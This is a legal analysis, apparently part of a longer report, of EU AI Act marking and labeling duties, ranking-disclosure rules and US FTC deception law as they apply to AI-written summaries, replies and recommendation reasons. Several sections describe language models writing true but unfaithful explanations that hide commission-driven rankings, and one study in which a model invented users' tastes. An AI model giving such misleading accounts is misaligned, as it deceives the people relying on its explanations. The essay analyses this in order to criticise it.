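It is also unclear whether a web page counts as plain text. In the glossary, Bontcheva and colleagues give text shown on a website as an example of "free-form text", which needs one layer of marking, and text inside an HTML file as an example of "containerised text", which needs two. But web pages are HTML files. Presumably they mean to distinguish the words a reader sees and copies from the file that delivers them. An AI Overview would then need only a watermark, while the same answer exported as a PDF would also need signed metadata. If regulators treated the page itself as the container, even a forty-word review summary would have to carry metadata, and its short length would no longer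 justify leaving it unmarked.

The waiver for short text needs a basis in the Act because a voluntary code cannot change the law. Article 50(2) first requires outputs to carry a mark, then requires the marking solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Because the feasibility limit appears only in the second requirement, a strict reader could conclude that even a weak mark is still compulsory. The Commission reads the limit more generously and does not oblige providers to use a solution that does not yet exist or cannot work in their setting. It judges feasibility objectively, so a small company is not excused because it lacks engineers.

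The Commission lets providers leave out the mark on some content generated in real time, such as in video games and virtual reality, if marking is not feasible and the people exposed know that the content is AI-generated. This applies only where people consume the content at once and nobody records it or passes it on. Bontcheva and colleagues do not require that people know this for short text, a comparable case. If a regulator extended that requirement to notification summaries, Apple's line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" would no longer be just a courtesy, because Apple would need it to justify leaving out the watermark.

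Ordinary readers may be unable to check longer text for a watermark. Signatories generally have to offer their detection tools free of charge, but Bontcheva and colleagues let them restrict the tools for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until better tools exist. The restriction is reasonable, because a weak detector available to everyone would produce many false accusations. But it fits badly with the idea that people receive the information when they decide to verify. Someone who doubts the 250-word tax answer may find that the only tool able to read its mark is closed to the public. The Commission says that providers must make the means of detection available to people who may be exposed to the content.

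Even an expert currently has to know whose detector to try. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a small public signal in the content that identifies the right detector.

### Published text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label certain AI content for readers. The Commission says people must be able to perceive the label without special tools or any extra action, so a provider's watermark cannot replace it. For text, the duty applies only when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The deployer does not have to label the text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

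Article 50(4) requires AI-generated text to be labeled only if it is published, as two of the Commission's examples show. If a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's recent decision, the newspaper must label the summary unless the editorial exception applies. If a chatbot writes a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see, nobody has to label it under Article 50(4), even if it covers the same decision and contains the same mistake. The Commission regards text as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another, whether or not they pay.

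The other conditions are easier to meet. Public interest covers politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. The Commission does not count a short text as informing the public if it does not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. But even four words, such as "Council rejects stadium plan", can communicate a fact. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require signatories to label even brief phrases, so a text too short to watermark can still need a visible label. A notice elsewhere in the interface may be enough.

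Most newspapers will hope to rely on the editorial exception, but the Commission sets strict conditions for it. Either a person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts, or a responsible editor must exercise real control, with the power to change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, a quick approval or a check by a second AI system is not enough. Someone must also hold legal responsibility for the publication and be publicly identifiable. The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, which describes its summaries as "newsroom-reviewed", would not have to label them in the EU if it met these conditions.

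The Commission considers the exception lost if AI substantively rewrites a text after the editor has approved it. If a newsroom edits an article and then has software condense it for the home page, the newsroom's review of the article does not cover the summary.

It will often be hard to tell from outside whether anyone reviewed an AI-written summary. Bontcheva and colleagues let media companies use their existing editorial procedures, and ask other signatories to keep a policy that names the person responsible and describes the review process. They do not ask anyone to document the review of each text, which is reasonable for a newsroom that publishes hundreds of items a day. A regulator can easily inspect the policy, which the Commission says is not enough by itself, but will have more trouble finding out whether an editor read a particular two-line summary.

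### Marks and labels on the example screen

The table applies both duties to the six elements. The Commission explicitly excludes the ranking, but the other results are inferences from the guidelines and the Code.

| Element | Mark under Article 50(2)? | Watermark under the Code? | Visible label under Article 50(4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-box completion | Probably not: a word or short phrase | No | No |
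| Suggested reply | Yes, unless it is only a word or two | Only from 200 tokens | No: private correspondence |
| News notification summary | Probably yes | No: too short | Probably not |
| Generated answer above search results | Yes | Only from 200 tokens | Unclear; probably not if written for one user |
| Product review summary | Yes | Only from 200 tokens | Usually not |
| Ranked list with a one-line reason | Not for the ranking; probably not for the reason | No | No |

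Suggested replies, notification summaries and most review summaries need a mark but no visible label. The same may be true of the generated search answer under these two provisions, although Google probably has to tell users that they are interacting with AI under Article 50(1). Suggested replies and these summaries are also the elements most likely to fall below 200 tokens. A company that follows the Code can therefore show many of them without a visible label or a mark that software can detect, even though it owes a mark in principle.

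Article 50(2) protects everyone exposed to generated text, including the recipient of an AI-suggested email reply, whom Article 50(1) leaves out. But a three-sentence reply is too short to watermark. A full-page letter from Google's Help Me Write could carry a watermark, and the recipient could in theory check for it if the sender had not rewritten too much of the letter and the detector was open to the public.

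Notification summaries are the hardest case under Article 50(4). Each one appears on one person's phone, like the private chatbot summary, but the phone's owner did not ask for it. When a newsroom sends an alert to a million people, their phones may all condense it into much the same sentence. If that sentence is wrong, the effect is close to publishing an error, as the BBC found. But the Commission's definition depends on whether many people can read a given text, so Apple has probably published nothing. It is also unclear who the deployer would be. Private use does not count, which rules out the owner and leaves Apple, but Apple could answer that it only supplies the feature. The BBC's editing would not help Apple, because the software rewrites the alert afterwards.

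If the newsroom instead generates the summary itself and sends the same text to all its subscribers, it is a deployer publishing text to inform the public, and it must either label the summary or properly review it. Two notifications could therefore look identical on the lock screen even though only one is subject to a labeling duty.

An AI Overview about vaccines or an election is plainly on a matter of public interest, and no editor reads it before it appears, but it is uncertain whether it counts as published. An answer written afresh for one person resembles the chatbot example. If a search engine stored one answer and showed it to everyone who typed the same question, a large number of unrelated people would read the same text one after another, which is how the Commission describes publication. The duty to label would then depend on whether the search engine reuses stored answers, which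 users cannot see.

A shop publishes its review summaries, because every visitor to the product page gets the same paragraph. These summaries usually fall outside Article 50(4) because of their subject. The Commission excludes AI-written product descriptions from the duty unless they include claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. On this approach, a summary reporting that customers like the color of a rucksack needs no label, but one reporting that a phone charger overheats, or that a supplement cured people's insomnia, may well need one. Few shops could claim that a person had fact-checked each of the thousands of summaries their software writes. Because a shop cannot easily predict which products will attract such reviews, it is safest to label every summary, as Amazon already does.

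## Rankings and the reasons given for them

Article 50 of the AI Act does not cover ranked lists because the software only puts existing products, hotels or films in order. It generates no content that must be marked, and the European Commission does not treat it as interacting with the user. But other EU laws require many companies to explain their rankings.

A ranking needs explaining because somebody chose the order. Ranking on several attributes involves a decision about how much each one counts, as a paper on digital markets published by the OECD (2026) points out. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, take independent advice as their benchmark and list fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to rank differently. Some are directly commercial, such as earning money on other companies' sales, and others are strategic or concern users' welfare.

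EU disclosure rules mostly concern a ranking's parameters, which are inputs such as price, ratings and past purchases. A platform could list these correctly without mentioning that it had tuned their weights to maximize its own commission.

### Who must explain a ranking, and where

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms, which store and publish information that their users supply. This includes marketplaces, because their sellers supply the listings. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. It must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. An honest account of those reasons would have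 to mention any commission that affects the ranking, but a platform could easily write "to show you relevant offers" instead. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty does not apply to search engines and does not extend to every parameter. Small companies are also exempt.

Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires much the same information for a different reader. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the regulation's ranking rules exist purely to protect business users, such as a hotel that wants to know why a booking site lists it on page four. The booking site must also describe how payment can affect a hotel's position. A search engine has no contract with most of the websites it ranks, so it must publish its description where anyone can find it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation. If it is repealed, none of the general duties described here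 to explain a ranking would cover search engines.

Consumer law has covered rankings since a 2019 amendment. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must tell them the main ranking parameters and their relative importance. The Consumer Rights Directive repeats this duty for online marketplaces, which must provide the information before the consumer is bound by the contract. Under both directives, the explanation may appear in a separate section of the site or app, provided people can reach it directly and easily from the results.

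The rule on paid placement is stricter. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher rank. Payment can be indirect, as when a hotel accepts a higher commission in return for a better position. A link to a general page would hardly be enough, because consumers need to know which results someone paid for. US deception law has its own rules on paid results.

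| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Users | Main parameters, reasons for their importance, options to change them | Terms and conditions |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Marketplaces and similar intermediaries; search engines | Businesses that appear in the ranking | Main parameters and their importance, effect of payment | Terms and conditions; a public description for search engines |
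| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(4a) | Traders offering product search across sellers, except search engines | Consumers | Main parameters and their importance | Separate section within easy reach of the results |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces | Consumers, before a contract | Main parameters and their importance | Separate section within easy reach of the offers |
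| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Annex I, point 11a | Traders that provide product search results | Consumers | Advertisements and payment for rank | In practice, with the paid result |

The search provisions of both directives, including the blacklist entry on paid results, do not apply to the ranked list on the example screen, because the user did not search for anything and the app used past activity to predict what they would choose. If the app is a marketplace, it must still explain its recommendations in its terms. If the seller of the rucksack paid for second place, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires the marketplace to mark that item as an advertisement and identify who paid. A shop that sells only its own stock is not an online platform, and a film service with a licensed catalog probably isn't one either, so neither has to explain its ranking under any rule in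 the table.

The explanation these laws require is general and usually appears in a document that few people open. None of the laws requires a reason beside the item itself, such as "Because you bought hiking boots", so companies that show one do so voluntarily.

If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, Article 27 requires a control for choosing among them that users can reach from the part of the screen where the ranked items appear. Very large platforms and search engines must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's preferences.

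Recent enforcement has covered both explanation and choice. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the marketplace AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the same issue. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopen the app.

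### Consumer law and the other elements

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also has a general ban on misleading consumers, which applies whether a person or a machine wrote the words. A trader breaches it by giving false information, or by presenting true information deceptively, if this is likely to change the average consumer's purchasing decision. Leaving out information the average consumer needs can also be misleading. Neither directive has a specific rule on AI-written text, so whether a trader must disclose AI authorship depends on these general tests.

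The product review summary is the element most exposed to legal challenge. The blacklist includes misrepresenting consumer reviews in order to promote products. If forty customers complained about a broken zip and the summary reported that "some mention the zip", a regulator might rely on that entry. The shop could reply that its software made a mistake and that the entry covers only misrepresentation meant to promote something. The general ban would then be safer for the regulator to rely on, because it does not depend on intent. The notice "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews" would not help the shop much, because the summary would still be misleading even though the notice accurately describes its source.

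A case based only on hidden authorship would be harder to win. If a shop printed the AI-written paragraph under "Customers say" with no notice, a regulator could argue that shoppers took the words for customers' own. The regulator would also have to show that knowing AI wrote them was likely to change what the average shopper did.

The same ban applies to a generated search answer that recommends products, so Google would probably have to disclose any payment for a place in it. Google's choice of pages to cite may also count as ranking under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which defines ranking broadly enough to cover different ways of presenting results. Search completions, suggested replies and news summaries seldom affect a purchase. An exception would be a phone's summary that shortens a shop's alert from "20% off orders over €100" to "20% off". This case is awkward because the shop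 did not write the shortened version and the phone's maker is not selling the goods.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's substance, including its rules on misleading omissions and its blacklist, so the duties on search rankings and paid placement should remain. The new subjects the Commission lists include manipulative design, influencer marketing, unfair personalization and addictive design, but not the labeling of AI-written text.

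Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act could still affect the reasons shown under ranked items. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. A shop selling its own stock has no duty to explain its ranking today and would probably have none under the proposal, but an invented reason beside an item might breach Article 10. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

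The proposed regulation is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect people well when AI agents or personalized prices are involved. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The same objection applies to the existing ranking rules, because an explanation in the terms and conditions helps only people who look for it.

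### A true reason that does not explain the order

Some software uses a language model to write the reason beside an item, such as "Shown because you like quiet hotels". Whether that reason explains the ranking depends on the information available to the model when it wrote the sentence.

Suppose a booking app gives each hotel a value from 0 to 1 for quietness, for how well its price fits the user's budget, and for the commission it pays the app. It then calculates

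score = quietness + 3 × price fit + 4 × commission.

| Position | Hotel | Quietness | Price fit | Commission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | Central | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Garden | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.9 |

The language model receives the guest's past bookings and a description of the Harbor, but not the scores. It writes "Shown because you like quiet hotels". The guest does like quiet hotels, and the Harbor is quiet.

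The stated reason can be tested by giving all three hotels the same value for quietness. The order does not change. If the hotels keep their original quietness values but have the same commission, the Harbor falls from first to last, and the Garden, which is quieter and fits the budget better, rises to first. The Harbor was ranked first because of its commission, which the stated reason doesn't mention.

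Maes, Michiels and Smets distinguish factual reasons from faithful ones in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*. A factual reason makes true statements about the user and the item, and a faithful reason also reflects what produced the recommendation. The sentence about quiet hotels is factual but unfaithful, and the guest cannot tell because everything they can check in it is correct.

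The app could show this reason and still comply with Article 27, as long as its terms named commission among the main parameters. The general ban on misleading consumers is a bigger risk. It covers true statements that deceive, including statements about a trader's motives for a commercial practice. The app could answer that a six-word explanation has room for only one reason and that no sensible guest expects more. That defense is weaker when the explanation omits a payment that decided the order.

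### How often generated reasons are faithful

Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, ran a similar test at Walmart with grocery purchase records. They gave language models 28 facts about a shopper and a product, such as days since the last purchase, and asked for a short explanation and the three facts that mattered most. They then replaced those three facts with typical values in the inputs to a separately trained ranking model. If the facts were important, that model should predict the next basket less accurately.

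The results differed sharply between datasets. On data from the delivery company Instacart, replacing the facts that GPT-4o had picked as important lowered a standard ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.046. Replacing the facts picked by a technique that inspects the ranking model itself lowered it by 0.039, so GPT-4o did at least as well on that measure. On another public dataset with far fewer products, replacing the technique's picks lowered the score by 0.084, but replacing GPT-4o's picks raised it by 0.032, meaning the ranking model did slightly better without them.

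In 3,599 Instacart explanations, the numbers in the text matched the data 99.6% of the time. A shopper who checked "you bought this in four of your last six orders" would nearly always find it true, but would learn little about whether those purchases affected the ranking.

Cao and colleagues tested only 100 shoppers per dataset. The language models never saw the ranking model, so the experiment does not show how well they would explain a ranking whose workings they could inspect. For real products, the researchers suggest using a conventional model to rank the items, a separate check to find the facts that matter, and a language model only to put those facts into words. They acknowledge that a fixed template might word the explanations equally well.

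Even when the same language model makes a choice and explains it, the explanation may not match how the choice was made. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) had language models recommend items to groups. The models' choices often resembled the results of adding up the members' ratings, but their explanations typically referred to averaging them. The mismatch may be harmless, because adding and averaging put the items in the same order whenever every member has rated every item.

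*FIRE* (2025) collects much cruder failures, in which generated explanations consist of vague sentiment, generic praise or irrelevant detail. One explanation for an Amazon product begins by saying that the writer isn't keen on Mel Gibson. Customer reviews are poor models for explanations because they describe a customer's experience and don't explain why software recommended the item.

People do not reliably give lower ratings to invented reasons. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) showed 216 people movie recommendations with reasons that a language model had written from different amounts of information. The reasons scored lowest, averaging 3.12 out of 5 across six qualities, when the model was given the recommender's actual path, for example from a film the user had watched, through its genre, to the new film.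 They scored highest, at 3.63, in a version where the model was given neither the path nor the user's viewing history. In that version, the model was instructed to make the system more transparent, and it made up tastes for the user.

Length may explain part of that gap. The reasons based on the real path averaged about one sentence, and participants tended to prefer longer texts. Participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, and Wardatzky and colleagues note that people might find it easier to spot false information about themselves. A guest who has never cared about noise would probably notice the sentence about quiet hotels.

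### Reasons with no information in them

A reason can also be empty, as in "We recommend this hotel because our system selected it for you". Researchers call such reasons placebic explanations. The idea comes from social psychology experiments in which people granted a request more readily if it came with a justification, even an empty one, such as when someone asked to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies".

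In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations for recommendations. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The study found that empty explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. With only thirty people in three groups, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

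Newer results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments, including one in which empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier and another in which they raised trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human. It also describes earlier work with chess puzzles, in which people did significantly better on tests after explanations with real content than after empty ones. Empty explanations may therefore increase trust without helping people decide.

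Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Their participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Fewer participants followed the AI in the group shown plausible explanations that did not reflect how the system worked than in the group shown no explanation. Participants leaned toward their own intuition, perhaps because a stated reason gave them something to disagree with. Most people have opinions about pop songs, though, and a traveler choosing between unfamiliar hotels has less prior knowledge to rely on.

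### An origin label on the reason

If the booking app put "AI-generated" beside "Shown because you like quiet hotels", the guest would learn that AI wrote the sentence. That could be useful to someone who thought it came directly from the ranking system. But the guest would not learn from the label that commission decided the order, or whether the language model had any information about how the app ranks hotels.

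The label would also be a poor guide to which reasons are faithful, and guests who learned to trust only unlabeled reasons could be misled. A programmer can write a template that mentions quiet hotels to everyone who once booked a country inn, even if quietness had no effect on the ranking, and that reason would need no AI label. The label would, however, appear on a faithful reason written by a language model that received the most important features from the ranking system.

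Some guests might also conclude that AI wrote the reason but had no part in the ranking, which is usually false. But if empty reasons are more persuasive when people think a human wrote them, a label could reduce undeserved trust. The benefit is probably small on a booking app, where few guests imagine an employee choosing hotels for them.

The explanation "Ranked mainly by the commission hotels pay us and by your budget" would be more useful to the guest. In the example, the app could produce that line without a language model, because commission contributes 3.6 of the Harbor's 6.5 points. Most real ranking models' scores can't be split so easily into points for each feature, so their operators would have to estimate each feature's contribution. The two estimation techniques that Cao and colleagues compared did not always identify equally important features.

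## When silence about AI is deceptive under US federal law

If the booking app with the quiet hotels operated only in the United States, no general federal law would require its owner to publish the main ranking parameters or disclose that AI wrote the reasons. The closest rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and does not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has to show that a company misled people, so a company may stay silent about AI unless its silence is misleading.

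### The three parts of deception

The FTC still uses the test for deception it set out in a 1983 policy statement. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material. A fact is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct.

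The FTC does not have to find a customer who was deceived by the claim, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The practice also does not have to mislead most customers, because under the 1983 statement a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. In a 1973 case about tire advertising, a federal appeals court thought a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers.

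The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and claims about health, safety or cost. For anything else it needs evidence or a convincing argument that people would have acted differently.

The FTC treats some omissions as deceptive, but not all. It explained the limits in 1984, in a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the cap. A company can deceive by telling a half-truth and leaving out the fact that would correct it. It can also deceive by staying silent when the circumstances imply a false claim. For example, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for ordinary use. The FTC calls any other silence a pure omission and does not ordinarily regard it as deception, because buyers may hold any number of mistaken beliefs and no seller could correct them all.

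For this reason, Section 5 creates no general duty to label AI output. Silence about AI is deceptive only if something else, such as a heading, a name or an earlier advertisement, implies that a person did the work, and if believing this affects what people do.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must prove a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A small harm to many people can be substantial, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a submission by a privacy research group. But a missing AI label rarely injures anyone by itself. If a review summary left out customers' warnings that a heater catches fire, the injury would come from the missing warnings, whether a person or an AI wrote the summary.

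Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a misled shopper or a misquoted newsroom cannot sue under it. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop. Fines usually follow only if the company breaks that order or has violated a specific FTC rule.

### A review summary with no notice

Suppose a shop displays an AI-written paragraph under the heading "Customers say" and removes the small line saying that AI wrote it. The heading implies that the words come from customers, so failing to disclose the AI's role is more than a pure omission.

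The FTC could measure how many shoppers are misled by showing the page with the notice to one group and without it to another. If 12% of those who saw the notice believed customers wrote the paragraph, compared with 30% of those who didn't, the missing notice would be misleading about 18% of shoppers, which is probably a significant minority.

Materiality is harder to prove. If the paragraph summarizes the reviews fairly, it is not obvious why a shopper would choose a different rucksack after learning that software wrote it. The FTC could argue that shoppers who know this give the paragraph less weight and read more of the reviews below it. The agency would need evidence of this and of its effect on what people buy or do.

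Small changes would make the case much easier. If the software wrote "I wore these boots all winter and my feet stayed dry", readers would assume that somebody had worn the boots, and they want personal experience from a review. If the shop wrote "Our editors read every review", that would be an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. If the shop had told its software to leave out complaints, the paragraph would mislead people about the product itself, and restoring the line "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews" would not correct that.

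### Who seems to be writing

Section 5 of the FTC Act hardly applies to a suggested reply in private email. Google has told the recipient nothing about who wrote the message, and a friend who taps "Sounds great, see you at six" is not engaged in commerce.

The analysis changes when a business sends the message. A guest who asks a hotel about parking probably does not care whether the employee accepted an AI-drafted answer. But a patient who pays for a doctor's opinion does care whether a doctor formed it. If a clinic sends "I have looked at your results" and nobody has looked, the message is false and plainly material. The same sentence is true if the doctor has read the results and approved the draft, and silence about the drafting software is then much easier to defend.

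In 2014 the FTC settled a comparable case against JDI Dating, whose dating sites used computer-generated profiles to message real members. Members had to pay before they could answer. The company labeled these profiles with a small "VC" symbol, for "Virtual Cupid", but the FTC alleged that users were unlikely to see or understand it. The messages were deceptive because people bought subscriptions believing that somebody was interested in them.

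### Paid results and commercial steering

Payment is the one fact about a search result that the FTC has consistently wanted companies to disclose. FTC staff wrote to search engine companies in 2002 and again in 2013, when the staff found that paid results had become harder to tell apart from unpaid ones. Their reasoning follows the deception test. People ordinarily expect a search engine to choose and rank results by relevance, so a paid result that looks like the others falsely implies that it was chosen that way, and the difference is likely to affect where people click. The staff recommended visual cues, such as clear shading or a border, and an explicit text label close to the paid result. They wanted paid results to remain distinguishable however search might develop.

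In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a statement on deceptively formatted advertising, which covers advertisements that look like news articles, reviews or search results. An advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source. The Commission considers the overall impression the advertisement gives. It
treats a false impression of independence as material, because people trust a reviewer more than a seller. It does not require a label on content that anyone would recognize as advertising.

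FTC staff applied these principles to generative AI in a May 2023 post, *The Luring Test*. They wrote that AI output "should distinguish clearly between what is organic and what is paid", and that people should know if a commercial relationship is why an AI product steers them toward a website or product. They added that people should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. They were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because it seems neutral.

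The 2015 statement represents the Commission's own view, while the search letters and the post are only staff guidance. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn the letters or the 2015 statement. In 2025, under new leadership, the FTC removed many earlier staff posts from its website, so a company should not treat *The Luring Test* as current policy. None of the three adds a duty to Section 5, so an undisclosed paid recommendation could still be deceptive even if the FTC withdrew them all.

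The staff's point about persons and machines goes further than the statute. Under Section 5, whether people must be told that they are communicating with a machine depends on what they have been led to believe and whether the difference matters to them. The staff's request about paid output has a firmer basis because materiality is usually easy to show.

The booking app would be at risk under the same principle. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU described its rankings as objective, but the FTC alleged that it sold the better positions. The case would be similar if the booking app were advertised as impartial but ranked the Harbor first because of the commission the hotel pays. Even without that claim, the FTC could argue that "Shown because you like quiet hotels" is a half-truth. The company might avoid liability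 by putting "Ranked partly by what hotels pay us" beside the list, although that is vague about how much payment matters.

Paid material is harder to identify in generated answers. An advertisement on a results page has its own box, but in a generated paragraph an advertiser may have paid for only half a sentence, such as "for wet trails, many hikers choose the Alpina 40". Readers who saw a "Sponsored" heading over the whole answer would know that someone had paid for something in it, but not which recommendation. A label on the sentence, or a separate box for the paid item, would fit the 2013 letters better. The heading "AI Overview" would satisfy neither the letters nor the 2015 statement, because it does not mention payment.

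### When a disclosure is clear and conspicuous

A disclosure needed to prevent deception must be clear and conspicuous. In its rules and guides on endorsements and reviews, the FTC defines this as hard for ordinary consumers to miss and easy for them to understand. On a website or in an app, the disclosure should be unavoidable, so a link to an explanation is not enough.

Amazon's line about its review summaries would probably pass. It uses ordinary words and appears directly beneath the summary, where readers can see it without tapping, though its small type is a weakness. The sparkle icon that many companies use to mark AI features would be much less safe because, like the "VC" symbol, it is clear only to people who already know what it means.

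A disclosure can qualify a claim, but it does not stop a false claim from being deceptive. If a heading reads "Written by our editors", adding "AI-generated" in gray underneath gives the shopper two contradictory statements, and the FTC would judge the overall impression they create.

These standards apply only when silence would be deceptive. A shop that isn't legally required to use an AI label does not violate Section 5 by printing one too faint to read.

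### The fake-reviews rule

The FTC also has a rule on consumer reviews. It formally proposed the rule in *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2023), and the final version took effect in October 2024. The rule forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or used the product, or what the reviewer experienced. It applies whether a person or a language model wrote the review. Companies that knowingly break it face fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

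This prohibition probably doesn't cover an honest summary of real reviews. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation by a consumer or purported consumer. A paragraph that begins "Customers like the padded straps" describes many people's opinions and is not presented as one person's review. The sentence about wearing boots all winter might count as a consumer review, especially if the shop displayed it beside a name and five stars.

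The rule also bars a shop from implying that the reviews it displays are most or all of those it received if it is hiding some because they are negative. If a shop hides its one-star reviews, summarizes the rest and writes "based on all 1,000 reviews", it may violate the rule and would certainly be making a false claim under Section 5. If it displays every review but its software plays down the complaints in the summary, this provision does not apply, because no review is hidden. The FTC would have to use the general deception test and could not seek a fine as easily.

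The same issue can arise earlier, when a customer is writing a review. If a shop offers suggested text, much as Gmail suggests a reply, a customer who has not opened the box could tap "Very comfortable, true to size" and describe an experience they have not had. In 2024 the FTC accused the writing service Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive, because its software could turn a few keywords into a detailed review. The agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, and now seems less willing to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for what users might do with it. But a shop that writes false experiences for its own customers to post would be in a weaker position than Rytr was.

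### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would make some undisclosed design choices deceptive. FTC (2026) describes the problem as companies manipulating their systems contrary to people's reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy. The Commission voted 2–0 to publish it. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. The FTC's main example of such a law is a Colorado law on AI and discrimination.

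Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for or expect, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim at accurate answers. A company that deliberately steers output toward some other objective without telling users breaks that implied promise and may deceive them. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it considers historical injustices. Under this theory, neither the company's motive nor a state law requiring the change makes a difference.

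If a company has promised nothing about its AI system's objectives, its silence about them looks like a pure omission. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC avoids that result by finding an implied promise in companies' marketing and in the basic appeal of AI as a tool for solving problems and providing information.

Most of the FTC's earlier AI cases involved a more specific claim. Workado, for example, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the agency alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. The agency can check a stated accuracy rate against a test more easily than it can check an implied promise of objectivity against a company's training choices.

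The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of technical limits. Hallucinations alone do not raise a Section 5 concern, although a company may be liable if it misrepresents how often they occur. Under the proposal, the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews would not by themselves make the overviews deceptive, but an advertisement promising a source for every sentence might be deceptive.

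A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives. The disclosure must make clear that the company is prioritizing objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect, according to an extract reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the disclosure must be more persistent and prominent the more its content conflicts with people's expectations. Even a prominent notice may fail if later marketing gives the impression that the system simply aims for the best answer.

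An origin label would not meet this demand. Suppose a phone maker configured its news summarizer to soften reports about one politician. The label "Summarized by AI" would disclose that software wrote the summary, but not that the company had deliberately biased it. The FTC would presumably want something like "Summaries may favor this politician", repeated often enough to change what the owner expects. That warning would fill nearly half of a twelve-word notification, and few companies would choose to display it, so requiring disclosure would probably end the biasing.

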